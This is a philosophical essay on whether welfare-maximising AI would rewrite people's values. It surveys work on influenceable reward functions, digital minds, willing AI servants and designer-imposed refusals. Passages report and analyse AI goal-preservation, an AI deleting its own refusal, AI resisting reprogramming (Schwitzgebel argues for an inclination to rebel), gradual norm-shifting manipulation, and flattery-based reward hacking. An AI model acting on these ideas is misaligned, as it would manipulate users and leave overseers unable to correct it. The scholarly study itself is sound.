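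Constraints face a further difficulty when someone cannot avoid breaking them. Suppose Tom has got himself into a position where he must rewrite the values of either one person or five. A bare prohibition rules out both options and gives him no basis for choosing between them. If we add that he should minimise his own violations at that moment, the theory begins to look like agent-relative consequentialism. We could instead say that the numbers do not matter, but few people would find that plausible. Hammerton argues that every theory with constraints faces roughly this choice, and concludes that agent-relative consequentialism fits common-sense morality better.

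Scheffler allows that rationality may involve more than maximising, and that a constraint might express some other part of it, so he does not claim to have refuted constraints. Defenders of constraints disagree about how strict they are. An absolute constraint would forbid changing Nora's values even if thousands of people would die as a result. A weaker constraint would permit the change to prevent a catastrophe, but would still forbid her neighbours from drugging her for a gain of 7 units of welfare.

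## What would maximising welfare do to the values of people and of AI systems?

Nora's neighbours would have to slip a drug into her food to change what she wants, but an AI system that recommends videos or gives advice already affects what people want in its ordinary work. If its designers train it to maximise welfare, and measure welfare by how far people's desires are satisfied, it may score better by changing those desires than by satisfying them. Some AI systems may also come to have welfare of their own, and their designers will then have to decide which desires to give them.

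### Preferences at which time?

If engineers built a very capable system that maximises the satisfaction of everyone who will ever live, it might persuade us all to be more content with the world as it is, doing slowly what the preference adjustment machine does. Or it might kill us and create people who are easier to please.

The engineers could try to prevent this by counting only the preferences of people who exist when the system makes a decision. Let

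Uₜ = the satisfaction, over the whole future, of the preferences that people have at time t

In 2030 the system maximises U₂₀₃₀, and in 2050 it maximises U₂₀₅₀. Hardly anyone alive in 2030 wants to die and be replaced by more contented people, so killing and replacing them would score very low on U₂₀₃₀.

But the system now has a different aim at each date, and it can foresee this. Suppose that in 2050 it will have to choose between preserving a valley and building a town there. The valley is worth 10 and the town 6 by the preferences of people alive in 2030, but the valley will be worth 4 and the town 9 by the preferences of people alive in 2050. If the system leaves its program alone, it will build the town, which is worth only 6 by U₂₀₃₀. If it rewrites its program in 2030 to maximise U₂₀₃₀ forever, it will preserve the valley, which is worth 10. A system that can alter itself will therefore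 do so at once. Its aim will then be consistent over time, but the preferences of whoever was alive on an arbitrary date will govern everything it does afterwards.

The preference-affecting view has the same problem if it counts only the desires people have at the moment of choice. A system that applied this view to Clara would have a reason to write her present desires permanently into its program, and would keep serving them after she had reconsidered and rejected them.

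We could instead count the preferences of everyone who has lived, will live or might have lived. That would give the system a single aim, but we would need a way to weight the preferences of people who never exist. Equal weights would not help, because for every possible person who wants the valley preserved, another wants just as strongly to see it built over. Hedonists avoid the problem because a given pleasure adds the same amount to their total whenever it occurs. They treat preferences only as causes of pleasure and pain, so they also have no objection to changing preferences.

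### A model of preferences that change

Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. But if its designers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may follow neither and instead soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly without guilt. She ends up satisfied and approves of what it did.

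The example comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, who built a mathematical model of such cases. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with a certain probability, and a fixed reward function gives the step a score. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score over a number of steps called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues add the changing mind of the person whom the system serves. Their model consists of:

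- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states of the person, θ, each covering preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability that an action will lead to a new state of the world and a new state of mind
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which gives the score that the person would assign to a step when in that state of mind

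This is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. The system's actions can now change θ, and the same step may score high under one θ and low under another. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob in his natural state never wants to see such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, and he scores showing it at −100. But seeing it once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at 100 and wants to go on seeing it. If doing nothing scores 0 for Bob in his natural state, and the system shows him conspiracies at every one of H steps, then the total, with each step scored by Bob as he is at the time, is

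−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2. Over ten steps, converting Bob scores 800 and leaving him alone scores 0. By Bob's original values, however, converting him is worth −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues call the first total the real-time reward. It closely matches a desire theory that counts every desire for as long as the person has it. A utilitarian who held that theory would therefore have to convert Bob, other things being equal. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already maximise something similar, with clicks in place of welfare.

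Carroll and colleagues prove that the result holds beyond Bob's case, for a class of cases with two states of mind, where the system can bring about the second state and nobody can reverse the change. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, every optimal policy makes the change, provided the horizon is long enough. Suppose that making a user less demanding lowers reward by 1,000 units at the start and then raises it by 1 unit a day. A system that plans two years ahead will not change her, but one that plans three years ahead will.

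Short horizons create a different problem. A system that considers only the next click will keep using clickbait, which attracts attention now but later makes users disillusioned with the recommendations. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Bob's scores would be the same if the system were persuading him to take up running, which he dreads before his first run and loves ever after. Most people would be glad of that influence but appalled by the one involving conspiracies. As Carroll and colleagues point out, we may not be able to tell from a case's mathematical structure how to judge it. A formula that uses only Bob's scores must treat the running and the conspiracies alike, just as Pareto indifference treats the honest argument and the secret drug alike when each person's welfare is the same either way.

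### Eight ways to score a life

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give such a system. This is what each implies for Bob over ten steps, if he starts in his natural state:

| Objective | What the system does to Bob | The general problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time: each step scored by Bob as he then is | Converts him | Making people easier to please often pays |
| Final: every step scored by Bob as he is at the end | Converts him | Only the person whom the system has influenced has a say |
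| Initial: every step scored by Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | Bob cannot change his mind |
| Natural shifts: scored by Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | The system may still change him, and cannot aim to improve on how he would have developed |
| Constrained: real-time, but his mind must develop as it would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Teaching and therapy become almost impossible |
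| Myopic: only the next step counts | Leaves him alone | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
| Privileged: every step scored by one "correct" Bob | Depends on the Bob chosen | Somebody must choose him |
| ParetoUD: no possible Bob may prefer that the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | The system may be unable to do anything |

The final-reward objective has a reasonable motivation, since people are often better judges of their lives in retrospect. But it is even more permissive than the real-time objective, because Bob's initial dislike no longer counts. The system would convert him even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues think that language models are usually trained in a way that resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

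Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences also has problems, though it seems much safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, and he later comes to his senses, the system will show him more conspiracies until he relapses. A system that serves someone's initial desires may also change those desires. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If it does, he will become a poet, hate it, and score each further step of the life at −10. By his initial preferences, the assistant should still make him a poet and go on encouraging him forever.

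This is awkward for the view that only existing desires count. As intended, that view denies people credit for creating new desires. But it also gives the assistant no reason to avoid giving Derek a new desire to stop writing, or to take that desire into account once he has it.

The last objective in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. Among such policies, the system chooses one that cannot be improved by the standards of one state of mind without becoming worse by those of another. This rules out converting Bob, because he objects in his natural state. But a policy is also ruled out if Bob would object to it in a state of mind that he will enter only if the system puts him there. If some sequence of actions could make him despise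 exercise, the objection he would then have is enough to rule out the running. Carroll and colleagues concede that doing nothing may often be the only policy left.

They remain cautiously hopeful because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should count. But an act consequentialist thinks every option except the best is wrong, so she has to decide which Bob's judgement measures his welfare. Her decision may determine whether converting him is obligatory or forbidden.

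### How far people can be moved

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of modest changes in people on real platforms, rather than of single videos turning them into conspiracy theorists. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Recommender systems also seem to make people's choices converge over time without leaving them more satisfied overall.

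None of this shows that a platform can replace what someone ultimately cares about, and a gloomier Facebook post may not reflect any change in values. Kanwal and Tran also cite research suggesting that people's own choices change their preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. But these systems were not designed to change anyone's values, and they reached enormous numbers of people. A small daily influence in the same direction might, over years, have a larger effect than any of these studies could detect.

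### Limits on influence

Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to express a preference about how one's preferences change, because each reward function scores what happens in the world and not the move from one reward function to another. Kanwal and Tran try to fill this gap. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Their system would estimate the person's well-being and maximise it, but only by policies that respect five "meta-preferences". In spite of the name, these are limits that Kanwal and Tran propose, not wishes that they found people to have:

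- The system should not set the layers of a person's preferences against one another.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs on which those preferences rest.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep the person's options open.

Under the fourth limit, the system may persuade Bob to run but may not show him conspiracy theories, because only the conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs. Bob's scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases under any of the eight objectives. The limit would not help Nora, however, since loving medicine more than painting isn't a factual error.

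The second limit has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a thoroughly converted man will endorse his conversion. The third is there partly to stop the system from going that far. Let Δₜ be the distance at time t between what the person is expected to prefer and what they would have preferred under some baseline, such as no intervention or, for a pupil, an ordinary human tutor. The system must keep every Δₜ below a maximum, and must also keep the total

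Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T

within a budget. Suppose the budget is 10, and the system gives a woman a lasting interest in birds that puts her preferences 0.5 away from the baseline. After twenty steps it has used up the whole budget, although nothing more has happened to her. Over a long enough period, even a small and welcome change will break any fixed budget, so designers would have to set the budget generously or judge influence over short periods.

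Kanwal and Tran admit that their list isn't uniquely correct, and that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. More basically, a utilitarian would ask why the system should reject a policy that would make someone's life go better overall, if its only fault is that it moves her preferences by 11 units when the limit is 10. The utilitarian could accept the limit as a precaution against bad estimates of well-being. But if the estimates were good, obeying the limit would mean accepting a worse outcome.

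### Minds that are cheap to please

A designer who can create minds does not need to change Bob's attitudes. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. On a desire theory, such a being might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once.

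One could object that such desires are too silly to count towards anyone's welfare. Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass, and others count only desires that the person endorses or that come with suitable feelings. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind could probably meet these conditions. It could want love, knowledge and achievement, get close equivalents in a virtual world, and endorse wanting them. This would still take few resources, because virtual goods need little to produce and a digital mind would not need housing or fall ill.

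Hedonists and objective-list theorists reach similar conclusions. Human pleasures evolved to be brief, and boredom and tolerance weaken them further. A designer could create digital minds without these limits. Such minds might also sustain more and deeper friendships than humans can, and for much longer. So the choice of welfare theory would affect which minds the designer ought to make, but on any of these theories they would probably produce welfare more efficiently than we do.

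Very strong desires are harder to engineer than easily satisfied ones. In standard utility theory, the strength of a preference has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so a designer can't make a mind count for more by multiplying all its utilities by a thousand. Comparing two minds requires a common scale. Scales that give every agent equal weight prevent designers from creating super-beneficiaries with very strong desires, but Shulman and Bostrom observe that such scales might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind.

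Maximising total welfare can cause trouble just because some minds need fewer resources than others to satisfy their desires. Suppose that a certain amount of energy can support one human being for a month or ten digital minds for a year. If a month is equally good for each of them, the energy produces 120 times as much welfare when used for the digital minds. Even if a month of digital life were only a tenth as good, it would produce 12 times as much. With a fixed supply of energy, total welfare is greatest when all of it goes to the minds that gain the most welfare per unit, except for what is needed to support any human beings who help keep those minds running.

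Maximising the sum might therefore do little to human values, because it would leave few human beings to have any. Shulman and Bostrom think that adjusting an existing person's capacity for pleasure may be more expensive than designing a new mind, and that radical changes might destroy the person's identity. A maximiser who had to choose between making people easier to please and replacing them would have to compare the costs. (Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend replacement. They warn that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe and that a naive way of respecting them could be disastrous for humanity.)

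On the preference-affecting view, creating satisfied desires is neutral, so this result doesn't follow. But once the digital minds exist, their desires count like everyone else's. Giving all of a scarce resource to a thousand minds that each need a thousandth as much as a woman does would then produce far more satisfaction than sharing it equally between her and them.

### Willing servants

A digital mind might also want to do something useful. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends designing robots with human-like intelligence to want to do work people find unpleasant. His main example is a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm. He grants that such robots would be persons and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he thinks slavery means forcing someone to work against their will, and this robot wants to do the laundry.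 In his view, if it ever reasoned its way out of that desire, making it continue would be slavery.

The usual objection is that we could then also engineer human beings who love drudgery, which most people find repulsive. Petersen replies that it is hard to explain why this would be wrong without relying on reasons that don't apply to robots. An Aristotelian may say that such people would miss the good proper to human beings, but there is no natural way for a robot to be. Petersen, a utilitarian, thinks the best explanation is that the servants would have less fulfilling lives. But if nobody makes the laundry robot, no philosopher robot need exist in its place. Making the laundry robot adds a contented life to the world, and it is hard to condemn that without also holding that each dolphin's birth makes the world slightly worse.

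If the same computer could run either a laundry robot with a welfare of 6 or a philosophical one with a welfare of 9, and their work were equally useful, utilitarians ought to run the philosophical one. Petersen's argument therefore justifies running the laundry robot only if there was no better use for the resources.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating AI servants even if they are joyful and free to leave. He argues that creating them would impair their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. One reason he gives is that everything such a servant wants derives from what somebody else wants. It wants to vacuum, for example, because somebody else wants a clean room. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife so devoted to serving her husband that she buys the clothes he prefers and invites the guests he wants to entertain,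 though even she has some independent desires, which the servant lacks.

His other reason concerns how the servants came to have their desires. Bales borrows a case from Alfred Mele in which a dean hypnotises Beth, a rather relaxed student, so that she becomes as industrious as her colleague Ann. Beth now has much the same psychology as Ann, but only Ann seems autonomous. Being shaped by others can't be the whole problem, because everybody's desires have outside causes. Bales thinks that an influence is illegitimate when it shows disrespect for someone's agency, as when we direct another mind entirely towards our own wishes. He also thinks there is something wrong with creating beings as "mere hammers in the hands of morality", so he would say the same about a mind that wanted only to do good.

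A defender of the servants may reply that making this mind a servant leaves nobody worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. Suppose a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. This can be wrong, he says, even if it makes some people better off, makes nobody worse off and increases total well-being. He also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn the couple even if the child's life were worth living.

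A utilitarian can't accept this reasoning about the restaurant. She can count the wife's annoyance, and the harm to the marriage if the husband makes a habit of it, but Bales has stipulated that total well-being rises even when all such effects are included. She must say that he did the right thing unless some other act, such as asking his wife first, would have produced even more well-being. Bales also calls autonomy a central good of a life well lived, but on an objective list theory of well-being, enough joy could make up for the lack of it, as it did for Nora.

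Schwitzgebel (2025) bases the argument of *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* on self-respect. He discusses Klara, the narrator of a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, an artificial companion to a sick girl who would gladly die to make the girl's life modestly better. He thinks creating Klara would be an atrocity, because she cannot see that she matters as much as the girl does. A soldier may admirably throw himself on a grenade to save a child's life, but a perfectly obedient machine would also make the mistake of dying to save the child's hand or to spare somebody a 5% risk of death.

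He concludes that any AI system with the moral standing of a human being should be able to reject its designers' values and should be inclined to rebel if they treat it badly enough. He thinks designers who want a machine that will never do this should make one without that standing. He allows an exception if all of humanity is at risk and only a safe, obedient superintelligence can save it.

Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine giving Klara a proper sense of her own worth while changing as little else as possible, and he thinks the world would be better for it. A welfarist who does not count self-respect as part of welfare can see no improvement in this, and may even see a loss. Suppose an obedient mind would have welfare of 8 and benefit its owners by 4, while a mind that sometimes refused would have welfare of 10 and benefit them by 1. The totals are 12 and 11, so the welfarist ought to make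 the obedient mind, even though its own life would be worse. Schwitzgebel accepts that a world full of delighted AI slaves is probably good by classical utilitarian standards. He says that he and the classical utilitarian will "probably just have to disagree", and he advises anyone whose theory approves of such a world to change the theory.

That advice will not persuade a utilitarian who has already accepted stranger conclusions. She can also ask whether the intuition about Klara is about Klara or about the human servants and slaves Klara reminds us of, whose masters usually made them miserable. Bales admits that he may be treating artificial minds too much like people, though he still thinks that any creature with sophisticated agency deserves respect. But if he is right, the reason to respect such a creature does not depend on how good its life is.

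### Altering minds that already exist

Petersen defends only robots that want to serve from the beginning. He considers it uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person, human or artificial, servile desires against their will. Bales also sets such cases aside, but he credits Wei Dai with a point that makes them hard to avoid. Engineers shape an AI system's desires through stages of training, so if it already has desires at an early stage, the later stages may amount to brainwashing.

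Whether this happens depends on when a system in training begins to have desires, if it ever does, and on whether it is still the same individual afterwards. If a system that loved mathematics in March loves laundry in June, we might say that someone has altered its mind, or that someone has destroyed that mind and made another. Petersen's distinction between designing a person and modifying one is easy to apply to Nora, who had been painting for years before anybody tampered with her food, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a program that changes a little with each of millions of adjustments.

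Maximising total welfare does not require us to distinguish between changing a system and replacing it. Suppose the mathematical system has a welfare of 6 and its owners would be 2 units better off if it did the laundry. They could retrain it, giving it a welfare of 7, or delete it and start a new system that did the laundry and also had a welfare of 7. Shulman and Bostrom point out that software can be replaced immediately. If the two options cost the same, both raise the total by 3, so an act consequentialist must rank them equally and prefer either to leaving the system alone. She can't share Petersen's confidence that modifying the system against its will is wrong, although he is also a utilitarian. For her, the system's wish to go on doing mathematics would make the change wrong only if frustrating that wish made someone's life worse by more than the change improved lives.

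Schwitzgebel thinks a self-respecting AI system should be inclined to resist people who try to reprogram it. For a utilitarian, that inclination is mainly a drawback. It may prevent owners from making bad changes, but it will also make good ones harder, so a designer who expects more good changes than bad ones should leave it out.

There could also be AI systems that have no welfare. One might pursue long-term projects, revise its plans and give reasons for refusing some requests, but feel nothing. According to hedonism, such a system has no welfare, so its owners may rewrite its aims as often as they like, provided that nobody else suffers for it. A desire theorist may disagree if the system has real desires. But if Bales is right that a certain kind of agency calls for respect, and if such agency does not require feeling, then the hedonist is overlooking a reason to leave the system's aims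 alone. Giving more weight to the system's welfare would not fix this, because on the hedonist's view it has none.

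## Can an optimising aim for AI dispositions exclude any means that maximises welfare?

A disposition is a tendency to choose or refuse certain things across many situations, and designers cannot build an AI system without giving it some. Suppose they adopt the optimising aim of giving AI systems whatever dispositions would maximise total welfare. They may hope this produces systems that never rewrite anyone's values without consent. Whether it does depends partly on whether they or the systems do the maximising.

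### Two ways to maximise

Suppose an AI system runs the pharmacy on Nora's island and could put the better drug in her food. If its designers built it to maximise total welfare, it will drug her whenever doing so has the highest expected W. Like a human act consequentialist, such an AI excludes no method in principle. It may ignore some methods in everyday work to save time, but it will reconsider them when enough is at stake.

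Alternatively, the designers do the maximising, by comparing the dispositions they could give the system and choosing the ones that would lead to the most welfare. The system need not care about total welfare, just as Parfit's best parents do not. It might refuse to rewrite anyone's values, even when it can see that doing so would raise total welfare. It would then sometimes do what act consequentialists call wrong because of a disposition they call right, as Clare does when she helps her child.

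An optimising aim can produce an AI that refuses to use a means that would maximise welfare. But the designers chose that refusal for its effects, which may change.

### When refusal pays

Suppose that a correct intervention in someone's values adds 10 units of welfare and a mistaken one removes 90. If the AI is right with probability p, its expected gain from intervening is

10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90

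Refusing scores 0, so it is best only if the AI is right less than 90% of the time. An AI that is right 80% of the time loses an average of 10 units per intervention, while one that is right 95% of the time gains an average of 5.

Letting the AI intervene whenever it is more than 90% sure could do worse than a flat refusal, because the results depend on how often it is right, and it may be overconfident. Suppose it is 95% sure in each of 1,000 cases but right in only 800. Its successes add 8,000 units and its mistakes remove 18,000, so a flat refusal would have been 10,000 units better. But if inspectors could pick out 200 cases in which it really is right 98% of the time, intervening only in those would add 1,600 units. The optimising aim would then favour a refusal with an exception for such cases, much as the best code of rules has an exception for disasters.

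Mistrust raises the 90% threshold. If people's fear of the AI removes m units for each intervention, the AI must be right more than (90 + m)% of the time. With m at 5, the threshold is 95%. If m is more than 10, refusing is better even if the AI is infallible. This is about the strongest case for refusal that the optimising aim allows, and it still depends on the stakes. If m is 12 but a correct intervention adds 30 units instead of 10, the AI should intervene if it is right more than 85% of the time.

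### A refusal held for its own sake

An AI that refuses to change people's values only because it has calculated that refusing maximises welfare will stop refusing when somebody persuades it otherwise. The designers might do better to make it care about leaving people's values alone for its own sake. It would then leave Nora's values alone even if it were 99% reliable, and she would have something like the robust respect that Pettit describes.

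But the designers still have their optimising aim. Suppose ten years of tests show that the AI is right 95% of the time, and the designers expect it to face another 1,000 cases. Retraining it to intervene would add 5,000 units of welfare. If the retraining would itself reduce welfare by less than that, their aim requires them to do it. They would be changing the AI's values so that it would change people's values, and the AI's sincere objection would matter only if it made the retraining harder or reduced somebody's welfare.

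Perhaps total welfare would be greatest if the designers also cared about the refusal for its own sake, and so would not retrain the AI. But the aim would justify their attitude only while that attitude maximised total welfare. After that, it would justify someone changing the designers.

The designers could also make the refusal impossible to remove. Suppose there is a 20% chance that careless successors would otherwise remove it too early, losing 10,000 units of welfare, and a 30% chance that the AI will one day be so reliable that removing it would add 5,000. Making the refusal permanent then prevents an expected loss of 2,000 units and forgoes an expected gain of 1,500, so it maximises expected welfare. If the AI does become that reliable, removing the refusal would increase welfare, but nobody will be able to remove it. An optimising aim can therefore justify making a refusal permanent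 without justifying the refusal in every case where it applies.

### Would an AI keep the values it has?

A sufficiently capable AI might have its own view about whether to keep the refusal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any intelligent agent has a reason to protect its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake, because it is more likely to act in ways that achieve them if it still has them in the future. For example, an AI whose final goal is to make paperclips will judge a proposal to make it want thumbtacks instead by how many paperclips would result. By the same reasoning, an AI that maximises welfare would resist designers who tried to add a refusal if it expected the refusal to reduce welfare.

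Bostrom lists four exceptional cases in which an agent might change its own goals. It might do so to make others trust it, to satisfy or frustrate other people's preferences about its goals, because it has a final goal about what its own goals should be, or because part of its goals takes up more storage than it is worth. The case of trust matters most here, because if patients avoid a pharmacy whose AI might drug them, a welfare-maximising AI could do more good by becoming one that never would.

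*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains when an AI could not just behave as if its values had changed. The paper describes an agent's goals by a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The agent should change its function if and only if it expects the change to score better by its current function. This will usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see its function. In that case, pretending may not be enough. For example, if a villain with a brain scanner will destroy everything you value unless your values change, you have to change them.

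So even a maximising AI could come to exclude a means, but its reason would depend on other agents having some power over it. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI far more powerful than everyone else does not have to worry about how others treat it. A refusal that exists to win people's trust is therefore weakest when the AI has that much power, which is when people would need the refusal most. Their paper opens with a story in which an AI that has adopted kinder goals searches its own program in case its former self secretly planted something to change it back, and the islanders would have the same worry about their pharmacy.

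An AI that wants to raise welfare but refuses to change people's values may still be free to delete that refusal from its own program, because the refusal concerns what it does to others. If the AI considers itself 95% reliable, its concern for welfare gives it a reason to delete the refusal. The designers could extend the refusal to cover the AI's own values, but if the AI then resisted anyone who tried to change those values, the designers could not correct it when they had made a mistake.

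### Virtues beside a wish to do good

The AI might also keep the refusal but get round it. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers an AI with two kinds of motive, loosely modelled on human ones. One is a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. On its own, this might lead the AI to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. The other is more like a set of virtues, such as taking pride in following social norms and respecting what people want.

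Byrnes worries that the concern for pleasure will eventually win. The AI can shift the norms gradually without breaking any of them, so that each step is acceptable by the standards of the time, until people agree to something they would have found horrifying at the start. He says the combination might still turn out fine. He is writing about a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does, and he offers no opinion on whether the argument applies to language models.

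A rule against manipulation would help if we could define manipulation exactly, but Byrnes doubts that we can. If we compared what a person wants with what she would have wanted without the AI, as in Kanwal and Tran's baseline, even telling her a surprising truth would be manipulation. We could instead require the AI not to care what people end up wanting, but a good teacher cares whether her pupils understand, and new beliefs often lead to new desires. Or we could ask what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.

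He also suspects that the everyday idea of manipulation relies on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's deepest desires have no outside causes. An AI that could predict people very well might find the idea of manipulation less and less useful. Humans who are good at influencing others tend to call what they do inspiration or leadership, and an AI could tell itself that it was only giving advice.

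A commenter on the essay is more hopeful. If a general intelligence solves problems by passing smaller problems to parts of itself, those parts must somehow avoid overwriting one another's goals, which suggests that a workable idea of non-manipulation exists. The commenter admits that the argument does not define this idea. Even without an exact definition, some cases are clear: secretly drugging Nora's food is manipulation on any sensible account, so an AI could refuse to do that while people still disagreed about whether advertising is manipulative.

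### An AI that learns its values from people

Designers who are unsure whether an AI should put welfare or consent first could let it learn the answer by asking people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows that such an AI may try to influence what it learns. His example is an agent that thinks baking someone a cake and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to value. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can also ask which is right.

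If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by its present values. If it does ask, there is an even chance that it will learn that cake is right and bake one, worth 0.5 by its present values, and an even chance that it will cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, so the agent doesn't ask, because it mistakenly judges its later actions by its present values.

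Suppose the designers correct this mistake, and the agent scores each future by the values it would have in that future. If it can already predict that the answer will be "cake", asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still scores 1.5, so it deliberately avoids asking. If its options were instead to make three cakes or cause one death, it would choose to ask.

Armstrong's solution is that no action should let the agent push its expected values in a direction it can predict. In symbols, for any action a, any fact h and any candidate value u,

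expected P(u is correct, given h and a) = P(u is correct, given h)

The agent can still learn, because an answer may change the probability a lot, but the possible changes must balance out in advance. This condition must hold for every fact h. Otherwise, the agent might avoid hearing a statement such as "the right option is whichever is harder".

Without some safeguard of this kind, an AI could manipulate people into telling it that manipulation is acceptable. Armstrong mentions leading questions, asking when people are tired, bribes and threats. He also outlines an "indifferent" agent, which maximises one utility function until its designers switch it to another, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch. Such an agent would let its designers correct it, but it also would not defend its own refusal to change people's values, so that refusal would last only as long as the designers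 wanted.

### Constraints from outside the sum

The designers could instead tell the AI to do as much good as it can *without* rewriting anyone's values against their will. The probability p would then not affect whether the AI refuses. If the AI became 99% reliable, it would still have to follow the constraint, even though this would mean giving up 9 units in every case where the constraint applied.

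If the designers adopted the constraint because it would produce the most welfare, they still have the optimising aim, and they should remove the constraint when it no longer produces the most welfare. If they adopted it because rewriting people's values wrongs those people, they can keep it at any level of reliability, but they are no longer choosing dispositions only by their effect on welfare.

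Published specifications for AI systems give both kinds of reason. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. It defines manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", and allows Claude to rely on evidence, sound argument, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. By this standard, an honest argument that makes Nora love medicine is acceptable and a secret drug that does the same is not, even if everyone would be just as well off either way.

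Anthropic does not include honesty in general among its hard constraints, the rules Claude must never break, but wants it to work much like one. Some of its reasons concern results. For example, Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seemed harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. But Anthropic also calls honesty a core part of human ethics and wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, and these reasons do not depend on total welfare.

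Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human efforts to oversee and correct it, including efforts to change its values, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. Anthropic's explanation is that training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values that nobody intended. This resembles the argument from the threshold, since nobody yet knows how reliable the model's moral judgement is. Anthropic asks Claude to give this priority during the current period of AI development, and expects to revise Claude's constitution. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not specify who must approve the revisions.

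OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explicitly separates the designers' aim from the model's. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow a chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users by authority. Hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophes or undermining the chain of command. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. OpenAI also commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or unhelpful time spent on the site, which limits one obvious motive for changing what users want.

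OpenAI says that it values people's autonomy, and that if a model obeyed only instructions it judged good for society, the company would be deciding a great many moral questions. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people consider obedience safer than Anthropic's approach. They fear that an AI with long-term goals could decide to evade human control for the greater good, even if it also has hard constraints. An obedient AI has less reason to evade control, but it protects Nora only if the people giving it orders, or the rules above them, protect her.

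### Is a rule-following AI safer?

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI that follows such a theory need not be safe. He distinguishes moral AI, which follows plausible moral rules, from safe AI, which doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. A rude, dishonest chatbot that only a few patient researchers can talk to is safe but not moral. A consequentialist AI that sacrifices many human test subjects to maximise expected welfare may follow a moral theory perfectly, but it is not safe.

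Rules can also have unexpected implications. For example, an AI with a strict rule against exposing anyone to serious harm without consent might try to stop people from having children, because no child consents to being born and nearly every life contains some serious harm. A ban on rewriting values is narrower, but it leaves open other means of maximising welfare, such as replacing people with minds that are easier to please.

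D'Alessandro thinks we should put safety first when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, and gives four reasons:

- We can usually reverse a safety measure, but we cannot reverse extinction.
- We may have good non-moral reasons to refuse what would be morally best, such as our own plans for the future.
- There may be no objective moral truths for an AI to follow.
- We may owe a kind of loyalty to humanity, as Williams suggested, even against an impartially better being.

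A utilitarian designer can accept the point about reversibility, because it concerns results. She cannot let human loyalty outweigh a larger total.

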